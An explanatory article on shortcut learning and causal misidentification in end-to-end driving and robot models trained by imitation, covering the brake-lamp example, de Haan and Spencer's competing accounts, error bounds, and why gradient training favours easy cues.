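# Shortcut learning and causal misidentification in end-to-end driving and robot models

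## How a model can predict the right action for the wrong reason

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering and pedal commands or a planned path. Many robot arms now run on the same kind of model. Most of these models learn by imitation. Engineers record a person driving the car or guiding the arm, then train the network to predict what the person did. The network can get very good at this by relying on something that merely accompanies the right action, such as a lamp on the dashboard, but it may then fail as soon as it controls the machine. This pattern is called shortcut learning or, in models that learn by imitation, causal misidentification or causal confusion.

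The approach goes back to ALVINN, a network from the late 1980s that mapped images of the road to steering commands. A later network, PilotNet, learned from human demonstrations to steer a car on real roads. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the development from these networks to current systems. Current systems usually keep some internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene, but count as end-to-end because all their parts are trained to serve the final plan. Guan and colleagues still rank imitation as the most scalable source of training signal for driving, since logs of human driving are more plentiful than interactive trials of dangerous situations. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe imitation as the main basis of large-scale robot control.

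### Copying an expert

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses supervised learning to train a model to predict an expert's action from what the sensors showed at the time. The expert is usually a person but can be a scripted controller or another trained model. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the procedure. Engineers record a long sequence of situations and actions, then split it into pairs, each containing the situation at one instant and the expert's action at that instant. They shuffle the pairs, and training treats each one as a separate example.

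A loss function turns each of the model's guesses into a number that grows as the guess gets worse. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common choice is the squared difference between the model's angle and the expert's. For a choice among a few actions, such as braking or not braking, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice. If the driver braked and the model had put the probability of braking at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the model had put it at 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training looks for the network settings θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that make the average loss over all M pairs as small as possible:

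minimise (1/M) Σ ℓ(aⱼ, f(sⱼ, θ))

Here sⱼ is a recorded situation, aⱼ is what the expert did in it, f(sⱼ, θ) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss. Nobody can search through all possible settings of θ, so training uses gradient descent. At each of many steps, the computer takes a small random batch of pairs, finds the direction of change in θ that would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves θ slightly in that direction.

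Each term in that sum compares the network's action with the expert's, not the reasons behind them. Two networks that brake at the same moments therefore have the same loss, even if one responds to people in the road and the other to a lamp.

Engineers check whether a network has learned a general rule or only memorised its examples by measuring its loss on recordings held out from training. This test detects memorisation well. But the split is usually random, so the held-out recordings come from the same drivers, cars and roads as the training recordings, and whatever accompanied braking in the training data also accompanies it in the test data.

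### Rules that pass the test

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify the rules that a network might learn by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on held-out data from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on both but fails when conditions change. Only the intended rule also works under the changed conditions.

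"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital alone was enough for a fair guess at the diagnosis.

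More scans from the same hospitals would not have exposed this rule, because the token would still have predicted the label. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data alone helps much in general, because very large datasets have systematic regularities of their own. Often several rules fit the data about equally well, and gradient descent tends to find one that is easy for the network to learn. The researchers also acknowledge that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

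### What the expert was reacting to

The intended rule is somewhat easier to define in driving, because the expert's action has causes and a good copy should respond to them. Suppose a driver is following another car when a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of both. Both drivers see her and brake. The lead car's tail lights come on, and so does a lamp on the following car's dashboard when its driver presses the pedal. A camera mounted behind the following driver's head would record the pedestrian, the lamp and the tail lights, and each would coincide with braking.

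The pedestrian causes the driver to brake, and the braking turns on the dashboard lamp. The pedestrian also causes the tail lights of the car ahead to come on, but in this scene those lights are neither a cause nor an effect of the driver's braking. They would have come on even if the driver behind had been asleep, and that driver would have braked for the pedestrian even if the bulbs had been dead.

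*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) credits the philosopher Hans Reichenbach with the principle that any correlation between X and Y has one of three elementary explanations: X influences Y, Y influences X, or something else influences both. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), when a common cause explains the correlation, X and Y carry no further information about each other once the value of that cause is known. For example, someone who already knows that a pedestrian is in plain view in the road learns nothing more from the tail lights about whether the driver will brake.

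A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the action, and so makes them correlated. The pedestrian is one example. The hospital in the X-ray case is another, since it determined both the token and the local rate of pneumonia. A nuisance variable is an input that is correlated with the expert's action but does not influence it. The dashboard lamp is always a nuisance variable, because it comes on only after the foot has moved.

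People call both a lead car's tail lights and the lamp on a driver's own dashboard brake lights, but only the tail lights can be a reason to brake. If the lead vehicle is a tall van that hides a pedestrian from the driver behind, that driver brakes because the van's tail lights came on, and is right to do so. A model that responds to a lead car's tail lights may therefore have learned exactly what the expert was doing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses the dashboard lamp as its central example of causal misidentification, in which an imitating model fails because it acts on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause.

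If the pedestrian, the lamp and the tail lights always appear together in a recording, the recording cannot show which of them the driver responds to. An intervention can, because it sets one variable from outside, regardless of what normally determines it, to see what it affects. For example, if someone wired the dashboard lamp to a switch and turned it on at random moments, the driver would carry on as before. Turning on the van's tail lights in the same way would make the driver behind slow down.

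*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes a coffee machine with the same structure as the dashboard. The boiler's gauge is a good guide to the pressure inside, but breaking the gauge so that it reads zero doesn't change the pressure. The usual notation uses "do" to mark a variable that someone has set rather than just observed. Suppose a driver has the brake pressed a tenth of the time. Then P(brake | lamp on), the probability of braking when the lamp is observed to be on, is close to 1, while P(brake | do(lamp on)), the probability when somebody has switched the lamp on by hand, is still 0.1. Behavioural cloning estimates probabilities without the "do", because recordings of ordinary driving contain no such interventions.

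### From watching to driving

For pure prediction, such as watching a film of someone else's drive and saying when the driver is braking, the lamp is the best cue. Kaddour and colleagues call a model's reliance on such associations a feature, because ignoring them would waste information. The reliance becomes a problem when the association no longer holds, and a held-out test does not reveal that risk.

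Much of the testing of driving models is open-loop, which means it scores a model's predictions against recorded expert behaviour without letting the model act. A typical score is the average distance between the path the model plans and the path the expert drove. Open-loop evaluation is inexpensive and repeatable, and it needs no simulator. But as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, it cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the model recovers from them, because the next frame always comes from the expert's drive, whatever the model predicted.

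In closed-loop evaluation, the model's actions affect what it sees next. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) call this the more faithful measure of driving quality, because every scene a driver meets depends on what the driver did before, including mistakes. Researchers run these tests in simulation for safety. The tests take much more work than replaying a log, because the simulator has to redraw the world after every decision.

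In the recordings, the brake lamp showed whether the expert was braking. Once the model is driving, it shows only whether the model itself has just decided to brake. If a pedestrian steps out when the model has not been braking, the lamp is off, so a model that brakes only when the lamp is on does not brake. This is a conflict case, a situation in which the shortcut and the true cause call for different actions. The recordings had hardly any such cases, apart from the split second before the expert's foot reached the pedal.

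Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it receives in use. Snow or an unfamiliar city can cause it. In imitation learning, the model's own behaviour also causes it, and the shift can then grow because each mistake changes the inputs to the model's next decision. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the failures blamed on causal confusion are just the result of this shift.

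*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected number of mistakes in a drive. Let ε be the probability that the model errs at a single step, measured on situations the expert visited, and let T be the number of steps in the drive. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. But a mistake can carry the car into a situation the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case the model then errs at every remaining step. A mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number is at most T²ε. With ten decisions a second for one minute, T is 600. If the model errs once in ten thousand decisions, Tε is 0.06 mistakes and T²ε is 36.

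That is an upper bound, and many tasks stay well below it. A car that has drifted slightly toward the kerb can often steer back, especially if the recordings show the expert drifting and correcting. But in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T, and a task may be one of these even if the model's error on held-out recordings is low.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. The engineers first train a model by ordinary cloning, let it drive, and record where it ends up. The expert then gives the right action for each recorded situation. The engineers add these pairs to the existing data, train a new model on the whole pool, and repeat the process. In the early rounds, the expert can take the controls for a share of the steps, so that fewer of the recorded situations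 are ones that only a poor first model would reach. Under the paper's assumptions, the extra mistakes then grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T², provided that the expert could recover from any single slip with few further mistakes.

DAgger can remove a shortcut without identifying causes. If the lamp-reading model drives in a simulator, it will soon approach a pedestrian with the lamp off, and the expert will label that situation "brake". After enough such labels, a rule based on the lamp no longer fits the data, and the model has to learn a different one. The expert's labels improve coverage, the extent to which the training data contain the situations and combinations of inputs that the model will encounter.

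The labels take a lot of work to collect, though, and collecting them on a real road would mean letting a half-trained model make mistakes. Spencer and colleagues add that people find it hard to label well in real time, because they have to supply quick, correct steering for a car that is not responding to it.

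## The dashboard brake light: an effect mistaken for a cause

The driving model that brakes when the dashboard lamp lights up is a thought experiment by De Haan and colleagues and was never built. They imagine two identical networks trained on the same recorded drives. Model A receives the whole camera image, including the dashboard, while model B receives the image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings closely, but only model B drives well on the road, because model A doesn't brake until the lamp is on.

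Model A has more information than model B but drives worse. This is odd because a network can always give an input no weight, so extra information should do no harm. De Haan and colleagues treat this combination as the telltale symptom of causal misidentification, and they designed their experiments to produce it.

### Adding the previous action

The experiments replaced the brake light with a record of the expert's previous action. In most control tasks the right action changes smoothly, so the previous action predicts the current one well but does not cause it.

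The researchers used five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three were the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were also networks, trained by trial and error to score well.

Each task came in two versions. In the "confounded" version, the imitating network also received the expert's previous action, as an extra, unlabeled input number for MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit printed on the screen for the Atari games. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the Atari screens were unaltered. The networks in both versions had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations.

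The networks reached almost no error on held-out demonstrations in both versions, but their scores in the tasks were very different. With more demonstrations, networks trained on the original version approached the expert's score, while those trained on the confounded version needed many more to get as far, or never did. In Pong, the network that received the previous action as input had a lower validation loss than the other network but earned less reward when it played.

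A 2018 workshop version of the paper reports the same reversal for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. There, de Haan and colleagues say they don't consider this ordinary overfitting, because the previous action still predicts the expert's next action in any recording of the expert. They call such inputs "true (not spurious) correlates".

### History in a driving game

An extra digit on a Pong screen is an artificial input. For an example closer to real driving, de Haan and colleagues cited results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Wang, Devin and colleagues, who had not set out to study causes. They trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks received the view through the windscreen and an overhead sketch of nearby cars and pedestrians, computed from that view. The expert was the game's own navigation system, recorded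 for 2.5 million frames. Every 30 seconds the team disturbed the expert's controls, then deleted the disturbed commands from the data so that the networks would learn from the recoveries but not the disturbances.

In one variant, the overhead sketch also showed the car's recent path. Wang and colleagues compared the variants on held-out recordings and then let them drive at eight new locations, with ten runs of about ten minutes at each. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's navigation took over, which counted as an intervention.

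| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's choice among nine possible actions. With natural logarithms, the two values correspond to typical probabilities of about 43% and 37%. So the network with history predicted the expert better, but it drove little more than half as far between interventions and had almost twice as many collisions. The collision counts vary a lot between runs, but the same pattern appeared when the team drew the overhead sketch with north at the top instead of the direction of travel. With history, perplexity improved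 from 0.969 to 0.853, while the distance between interventions fell from 235.85 to 96.70.

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings. The figures are strong evidence that history improved prediction and damaged driving, but weaker evidence of why, since they don't show which features the network used. Wang and colleagues themselves blamed cloning for tending to overfit to the expert's data distribution. They also found that adding a road map to the sketch shortened the distance to 218.94 without improving perplexity, so an extra input can apparently make driving worse even when it doesn't improve prediction.

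### The causal graph

De Haan and colleagues explain the symptom with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Let Xₜ be the list of n inputs at time t, and Aₜ the expert's action. Some inputs have an arrow to Aₜ, and the others are nuisance variables. The previous moment, Zₜ = (Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁), has an arrow to every input in Xₜ.

In the previous moment of the braking scene, a pedestrian was in the road and the driver's foot was on the brake. The pedestrian is still there and the brake has lit the lamp, so the pedestrian and the lamp now appear together. The lamp therefore predicts the driver's next action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues call the previous moment, Zₜ, the confounder.

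When the model drives, the previous action Aₜ₋₁ is its own, so the brake light no longer reliably indicates what an expert would do. De Haan and colleagues conclude that a policy can withstand every such shift only if it relies solely on true causes. Formally, it must correctly model P(Aₜ | do(Xₜ)), the expert's response when the inputs are set by outside intervention. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that does this must have the correct arrows in its causal graph.

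Standard algorithms for inferring causes from recordings check whether an input still carries information about the action once the common cause Zₜ is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this check on MountainCar. By themselves, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action, a nuisance variable, carried 0.654. Once Zₜ was known, the real causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the previous action 0.027. These values are all near zero, which would suggest that none of the inputs causes the action, and the highest belongs to the nuisance variable.

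The check fails because the simulated car obeys fixed laws of motion. Its position and speed follow from its previous state, so they add no information for anyone who already knows that state, even though the expert is reacting to them. Real driving has many inputs like this. De Haan and colleagues therefore concluded that finding the causes would require intervention.

### Searching for the right inputs

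Each of the n inputs may or may not be a cause of the action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. MountainCar has three inputs when the previous action is included, which gives eight possible sets. The remedy is to train a policy for every set, then test the policies to find the right set.

Training 2ⁿ separate networks would soon become impossible, so a single network does the work of all of them. A mask G, a list of n zeros and ones, marks the inputs that the policy may use. The network computes

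action = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item, so that a zero in G blanks out the matching input. The network also receives G itself, which lets it distinguish a blanked input from one that happens to be zero. For each training example the computer draws a mask at random, with all sets equally likely, and gradient descent lowers the usual imitation loss. Afterwards, fixing G gives a policy that relies on that set of inputs only.

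If rewards are available, the search then goes like this:

1. Pick a mask, let its policy run for a whole episode, and record the total reward.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from the mask, as w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ + b. The weight wᵢ estimates how much the policy gains from seeing input i.
3. Draw the next mask with probability proportional to exp(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ), so that helpful inputs turn up more often, and repeat.
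4. After the last episode, keep the most probable mask.

The regression needs only n weights instead of a score for each of the 2ⁿ sets, but it assumes that each input adds to the reward independently of the others.

The alternative is to ask an expert. The computer runs a random mixture of the policies, collects the situations they reach, and selects those in which policies with different masks disagree most. The expert gives the right action for each, and the search favours masks whose policies match the expert's answers. A pedestrian in the road with the dashboard light off would be an ideal situation to ask about. DAgger, by contrast, doesn't select situations that distinguish one possible cause from another.

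Masking only makes sense if each input represents a distinct feature, which a single pixel doesn't. So for the Atari games, the researchers first trained a network called a β-VAE to compress each screen into a short list of numbers and rebuild the screen from it. The training encourages each number to represent a separate feature. The lists had 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, and even 30 inputs allow over a billion masks.

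On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward search closed most of the performance gap with the original version within tens of episodes, and the researchers verified that it had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. On Pong and UpNDown, it performed as well as a network that used the same compressed screens but had never seen the digit. It also helped on Enduro. Compressing the screens reduced performance somewhat. When the researchers varied the parts of a Pong screen that the search had labelled as nuisance, the digit changed but the ball and paddles did not.

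Expert queries closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper. They took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring well.

The method also depends on having inputs that are already separate. In one test, the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs with a random rotation, so that each number combined all three. The score fell from −137 to −145 with the reward search and from −140 to −165 with expert queries (closer to zero is better). The researchers say they validated the remedy only in synthetic settings, which were simpler than the realistic ones they had in mind. Using the reward search on a real car would mean testing policies on the road to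 find out which ones ignore pedestrians, so it would need a good simulator.

Some later remedies use masking without the search. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) presents OREO, which randomly hides whole objects during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. OREO beat other regularisation and causality-based methods on a range of Atari games and in the driving simulator CARLA. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to direct the network towards relevant parts of the image, and improves OREO when combined with it.

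### Is it a causal fault at all?

Spencer and colleagues accept that these failures happen but reject the explanation. They point out that the supposed confounder Zₜ is not hidden, because the recordings include the previous state and action. In these experiments, the network also receives everything the expert reacted to.

Spencer and colleagues use the textbook definition, under which an input s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | s) differs from P(a | do(s)). These probabilities differ when the input is the lamp alone, but not when it also includes the pedestrian. With a pedestrian in the road, the driver brakes whether the lamp is on or off, and regardless of what turned it on. De Haan and colleagues call any common cause a confounder, while Spencer and colleagues reserve the word for one that distorts what the learner can estimate from its complete input.

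If every relevant variable is observed and the data are unlimited and include every combination of inputs, cloning converges on the expert's policy without any causal reasoning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that a cloned policy can match the expert when there are no unobserved confounders. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists de Haan and colleagues among the researchers who do not explicitly model such confounders. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to limited data or to misspecification, meaning that the network cannot represent the expert's rule. Either problem leaves some error. The network relies on a strongly predictive input, and feedback from its own actions then leads it into situations where that input is misleading. Spencer and colleagues concede that a cause the learner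 cannot observe would do damage even with unlimited data.

Spencer and colleagues also trained cloned policies on several standard control tasks, using 25 expert runs per task. On MountainCar, the expert scored −99.6, a network that saw the previous action scored −105.4, and a network that did not see it scored −107.8. The scores varied by around 16 points, so the experiment did not reproduce the harm that de Haan and colleagues had found. Spencer and colleagues say that they also repeated experiments in which others had reported that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks.

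Their own table is less clear. Adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d, and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant, a four-legged robot. The scores varied too much for either drop to be firm evidence of harm, but the results hardly show that the extra input is safe.

Some results from de Haan and colleagues favour the statistical reading. In some tasks, the confounded network caught up after enough demonstrations. They also tried GAIL, a method in which the learner practises in the environment while a second network is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. GAIL has no step for identifying causes, but on Hopper it learned about equally well with and without the previous action as an input. However, it took about 1,500 episodes.

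### Three regimes

If the fault is covariate shift, the worst case is T²ε mistakes, according to Ross and colleagues. Spencer and colleagues note that cloning often does much better, and they divide imitation problems into three regimes to explain why.

In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert's policy, so with enough data ε approaches zero, and the bound does too. The advice is to collect more data and use a sufficiently flexible network. Spencer and colleagues place the usual benchmark tasks in this regime and consider them too easy to reveal the problems that real robots face.

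In the middle, "Goldilocks" regime, the network cannot represent the expert exactly, so some error always remains. But the expert has visited, at least occasionally, every situation that the learner will reach. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a situation and how often the expert does. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. An error rate of ε on the expert's situations can become at most Cε on the learner's. Each error costs at most u, and there are T steps, so the total extra cost is at most

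TCuε

or T²ε, whichever is smaller. Take the earlier example of a one-minute drive, with T = 600 and ε = 1/10,000. If C is 10 and u is 3, TCuε comes to 1.8, compared with 36 for T²ε. If C is 1,000, TCuε would be 180, and the older bound of 36 is the one that counts.

In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the expert, and the learner reaches situations that the expert never visited. C is then infinite, and a cost of order T²ε can be unavoidable without further access to the expert. DAgger measures errors in the situations the learner reaches, which removes C from the formula and leaves uTε. This helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action takes the car off a bridge, u is about as large as T, and no method has a better guarantee than T²ε.

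For the middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that need a simulator but no new answers from the expert. In the simplest version, the current model drives in the simulator, and the method estimates how often the model visits each recorded situation relative to the expert. It multiplies the loss on each situation by this ratio, so that errors count more in situations the model visits more often than the expert did, then retrains the model and repeats. If the estimated ratios are accurate, the gap between the model's performance and the expert's grows with T instead of T². The published scores are for plain cloning because it already did so well on the benchmarks that ALICE had no room to improve on it. The paper therefore supports ALICE with proofs but not with a demonstration on a hard task.

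Later theory is more favourable still to cloning in the easy regime. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss. They show that the shortfall from the expert grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the expert is deterministic and the network can represent it and uses the same weights at every step. They leave a thorough study of misspecified networks, which cannot represent the expert, to others. Spencer and colleagues expect the serious problems to arise with these networks.

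### A table with an empty row

A small invented dataset makes the dispute easier to follow. Suppose engineers record 100 clips of 100 frames each. A pedestrian steps out ten frames before the end of every clip, the driver brakes at once, and the clip stops while the pedestrian is still in the road. The lamp comes on one frame after the driver starts to brake. Here are two rules that a network might learn from the clips:

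| Pedestrian | Lamp | Frames recorded | Driver | Rule 1: brake for a pedestrian | Rule 2: brake for a pedestrian or a lit lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 9,000 | Drives on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Yes | Off | 100 | Brakes | Brake | Brake |
| Yes | On | 900 | Brakes | Brake | Brake |
| No | On | 0 | Not recorded | Drive on | Brake |

A rule that used only the lamp would be wrong in the 100 frames (1% of the data) in which the driver has just started to brake. A sufficiently flexible network trained for long enough could learn to avoid this error. Rules 1 and 2 are both right in every recorded frame. They give different answers only when the lamp is on and the road is empty, which never happens in the clips, so neither the data nor a held-out test made from similar clips can be used to tell them apart.

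Suppose the model brakes for a shadow once in every ten thousand frames on the road. With rule 1, it drives on in the next frame, so a one-minute drive of 600 frames on an empty road contains 0.06 wrong decisions on average. With rule 2, the false alarm lights the lamp, which keeps the brake on for the rest of the drive. The average rises to about 18 wrong decisions, half of the T²ε limit of 36. Rule 2 also keeps the car stopped after a real pedestrian has crossed and walked away, which resembles the inertia failures seen in driving models.

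De Haan and colleagues can explain this as rule 2 treating an effect of braking as a cause of it. Spencer and colleagues can explain it as the model's own action taking it into a situation the expert never visited, so C is infinite. Both teams agree that held-out loss cannot reveal the problem. Even the argument about confounding depends only on the empty row. In the other rows, P(brake | pedestrian, lamp) is the same whether the lamp came on by itself or somebody switched it on. The recordings give no value for that probability in the empty row, but an experimenter could get one by switching the lamp on by hand on a clear road.

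More data would help only if it included the missing case. A million more clips that end at the same point would still leave the row for lamp on and no pedestrian empty. Letting each clip run until the driver pulls away would add about 100 such frames, in which the driver releases the brake. Rule 2 would then be wrong about 1% of the time and rule 1 never. Spencer and colleagues likewise require full coverage as well as unlimited data. ALICE couldn't fill the gap, because it can only give more weight to frames that were recorded. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues wouldn't help either, because it covers tasks of the same length as the demonstrations, and these clips end before the driver pulls away.

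The practical disagreement is about what to change. De Haan and colleagues would change the inputs. A policy that doesn't receive the lamp as an input cannot follow rule 2, so it handles the empty row correctly without any examples of it. But they need test drives or an expert to discover that the lamp is the input to remove, and both also supply evidence about situations missing from the recordings. Spencer and colleagues would keep the inputs and change the data or their weighting. They have a good reason, since a controller often needs its past actions to move smoothly, and a mask can only keep or drop an input entirely.

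Choosing the right inputs doesn't prevent all drift either. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) cloned an expert that steers a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, using only inputs that a causal analysis had approved. The clone reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71.2% in a large one, where it wandered off the demonstrated route and couldn't get back. They treat missing coverage and unobserved causes as separate problems and argue that their remedies can work together.

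Some researchers still maintain that more data cannot solve certain cases. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, keep a large robot model fixed and train a small network to correct it. Whenever a person takes over the robot, the small network learns the difference between the person's action and the one the large model would have taken. Guo and colleagues prove that if the small network is also given the large model's action as an input, the task becomes equivalent to learning the person's whole action from scratch, because the network can cancel out the large model's contribution. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Success fell to 40% with a correction network that received the large model's action, and rose to 95% with one that received only the size of the large model's movement.

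Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion and say that no amount of data removes the shortcut. The proof does hold for any amount of data, but by their own account the harm arises because a small network with a handful of corrections cannot learn the whole task. Spencer and colleagues named the same two faults, too little data and too limited a model.

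## Why gradient training settles on the easier cue

When several rules fit the recordings equally well, the training procedure determines which one a network learns. Researchers study this with small datasets that include both a shortcut and a core feature, the input that determines the label. They vary the strength of each and see what the network learns. Most of these datasets are for image classification, but training works the same way for a behavior-cloned driving model that chooses between braking and driving on.

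### A model with two weights

Logistic regression is simple enough to follow by hand. Let the label y be +1 for braking and −1 for driving on. The model receives two numbers. The core feature x₁ always equals y. The shortcut x₂ has size 4 and agrees with y in 95% of examples, so it is 4y in those and −4y in the other 5%, which are the conflict cases. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse datasets of this form. The model computes

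f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and brakes if f is positive. Its loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = yf is the margin. The margin is positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. A gradient step changes each weight wᵢ in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

yxᵢ / (1 + e^m)

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) scales an example's effect on the weight updates, where m is the example's margin. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero and falls towards zero as the margin grows.

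Both weights start at zero, so every example has a pull of 0.5. The core weight grows at a rate of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the shortcut weight at 0.5 × 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8. Each weight multiplies its input, so the core's contribution to the output grows at 0.5 and the shortcut's at 1.8 × 4 = 7.2. The shortcut's contribution therefore grows 14.4 times as fast, although the core feature is more reliable. Without the conflict cases the ratio would be 16, because the shortcut's size of 4 counts twice, once in the gradient and once in the output.

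With a step size of 0.01, the shortcut contributes about 2.1 to the output after 100 steps, and the core about 0.2. The model is right in 95% of cases and wrong in every conflict case. By then, each conflict case produces a much larger gradient than an ordinary example. The shortcut's contribution peaks at just over 2.5 and starts to fall, while the core's keeps growing. After about 2,400 steps the two are equal, and from then on the model gets the conflict cases right too.

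Given unlimited time, gradient descent on data like these approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the set of weights of fixed length that makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible. Any weight on the shortcut lowers the margin of the conflict cases, so the limiting solution gives it none. But training approaches this limit slowly. The shortcut's contribution levels off at about 1.5, and its share of the output shrinks only because the core's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The share takes about 130 million steps to fall to 10% and more than 300 trillion to fall to 5%.

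If the shortcut agrees with y in every example, the maximum-margin solution gives it 4 times the weight of the other cue, and it contributes 16 times as much to the output. Reversing the shortcut then changes the output from 17 units in the right direction to 15 in the wrong one, which flips the prediction. Longer training doesn't help, because every gradient step moves the two weights in this same 1 to 4 ratio. Robot datasets in which each scene always comes with the same task are close to this case.

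### Two kinds of skew

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the slow recovery in the first case to a statistical skew. The shortcut agrees with the label more often than not, so early training steps put weight on it, and later steps are too small to remove that weight quickly. They prove, for linear models, that the shortcut's contribution relative to the core's shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. The constant of proportionality grows with the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and is zero if that share is one half.

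Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks. They built a balanced dataset that contained every image twice, once with a shortcut that matched the label and once with one that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin solution, so any extra reliance on the shortcut had to come from how training proceeded. They tested a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a ResNet, a common type of image network, on small photographs. Both networks were more easily misled by a changed shortcut after training on the lopsided data than after training on the balanced data.

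Unlike the core feature in the two-weight model, the shape of a digit or a pedestrian is not a single clean number. Nagarajan and colleagues found that this difference alone can make even the maximum-margin solution put weight on the shortcut. They sorted images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into 0–4 and 5–9. They turned each image into a long list of numbers from which a linear model could separate the two classes perfectly, then added one more number as the shortcut. At test time, the shortcut always contradicted the label. The more often it had agreed with the label in training, the lower the maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy was.

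The maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut because it has the smallest weights of any classifier that achieves a margin of at least 1 on every example. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more digits, probably because a larger sample contains more unusual ones. A classifier that uses the shortcut for the majority has to fit only the few conflict cases by shape, so it needs much smaller weights than one that fits every digit by shape, a difference known as the geometric skew.

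Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the conflict cases by shape, divided by the size needed to fit everything by shape. For a shortcut of size 1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight w in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the shortcut's weight w is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6, enough to flip a prediction that had a margin of 1. If r is 1, w is at most zero. The theorem covers only linear models, but the researchers use the same reasoning to explain several failures of ResNets. In one experiment, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a few green, so that the tint did not predict the animal. When they tinted every test image green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

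### Gradient starvation

The shrinking pull of well-classified examples also slows the learning of other features. If a shortcut alone gives an example a margin of 5, the example's pull is about 0.007, roughly 1/75 of what it was at the start. Even if the example contains a pedestrian, it now contributes almost nothing to learning what pedestrians look like. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), after finding that features that appear often in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones.

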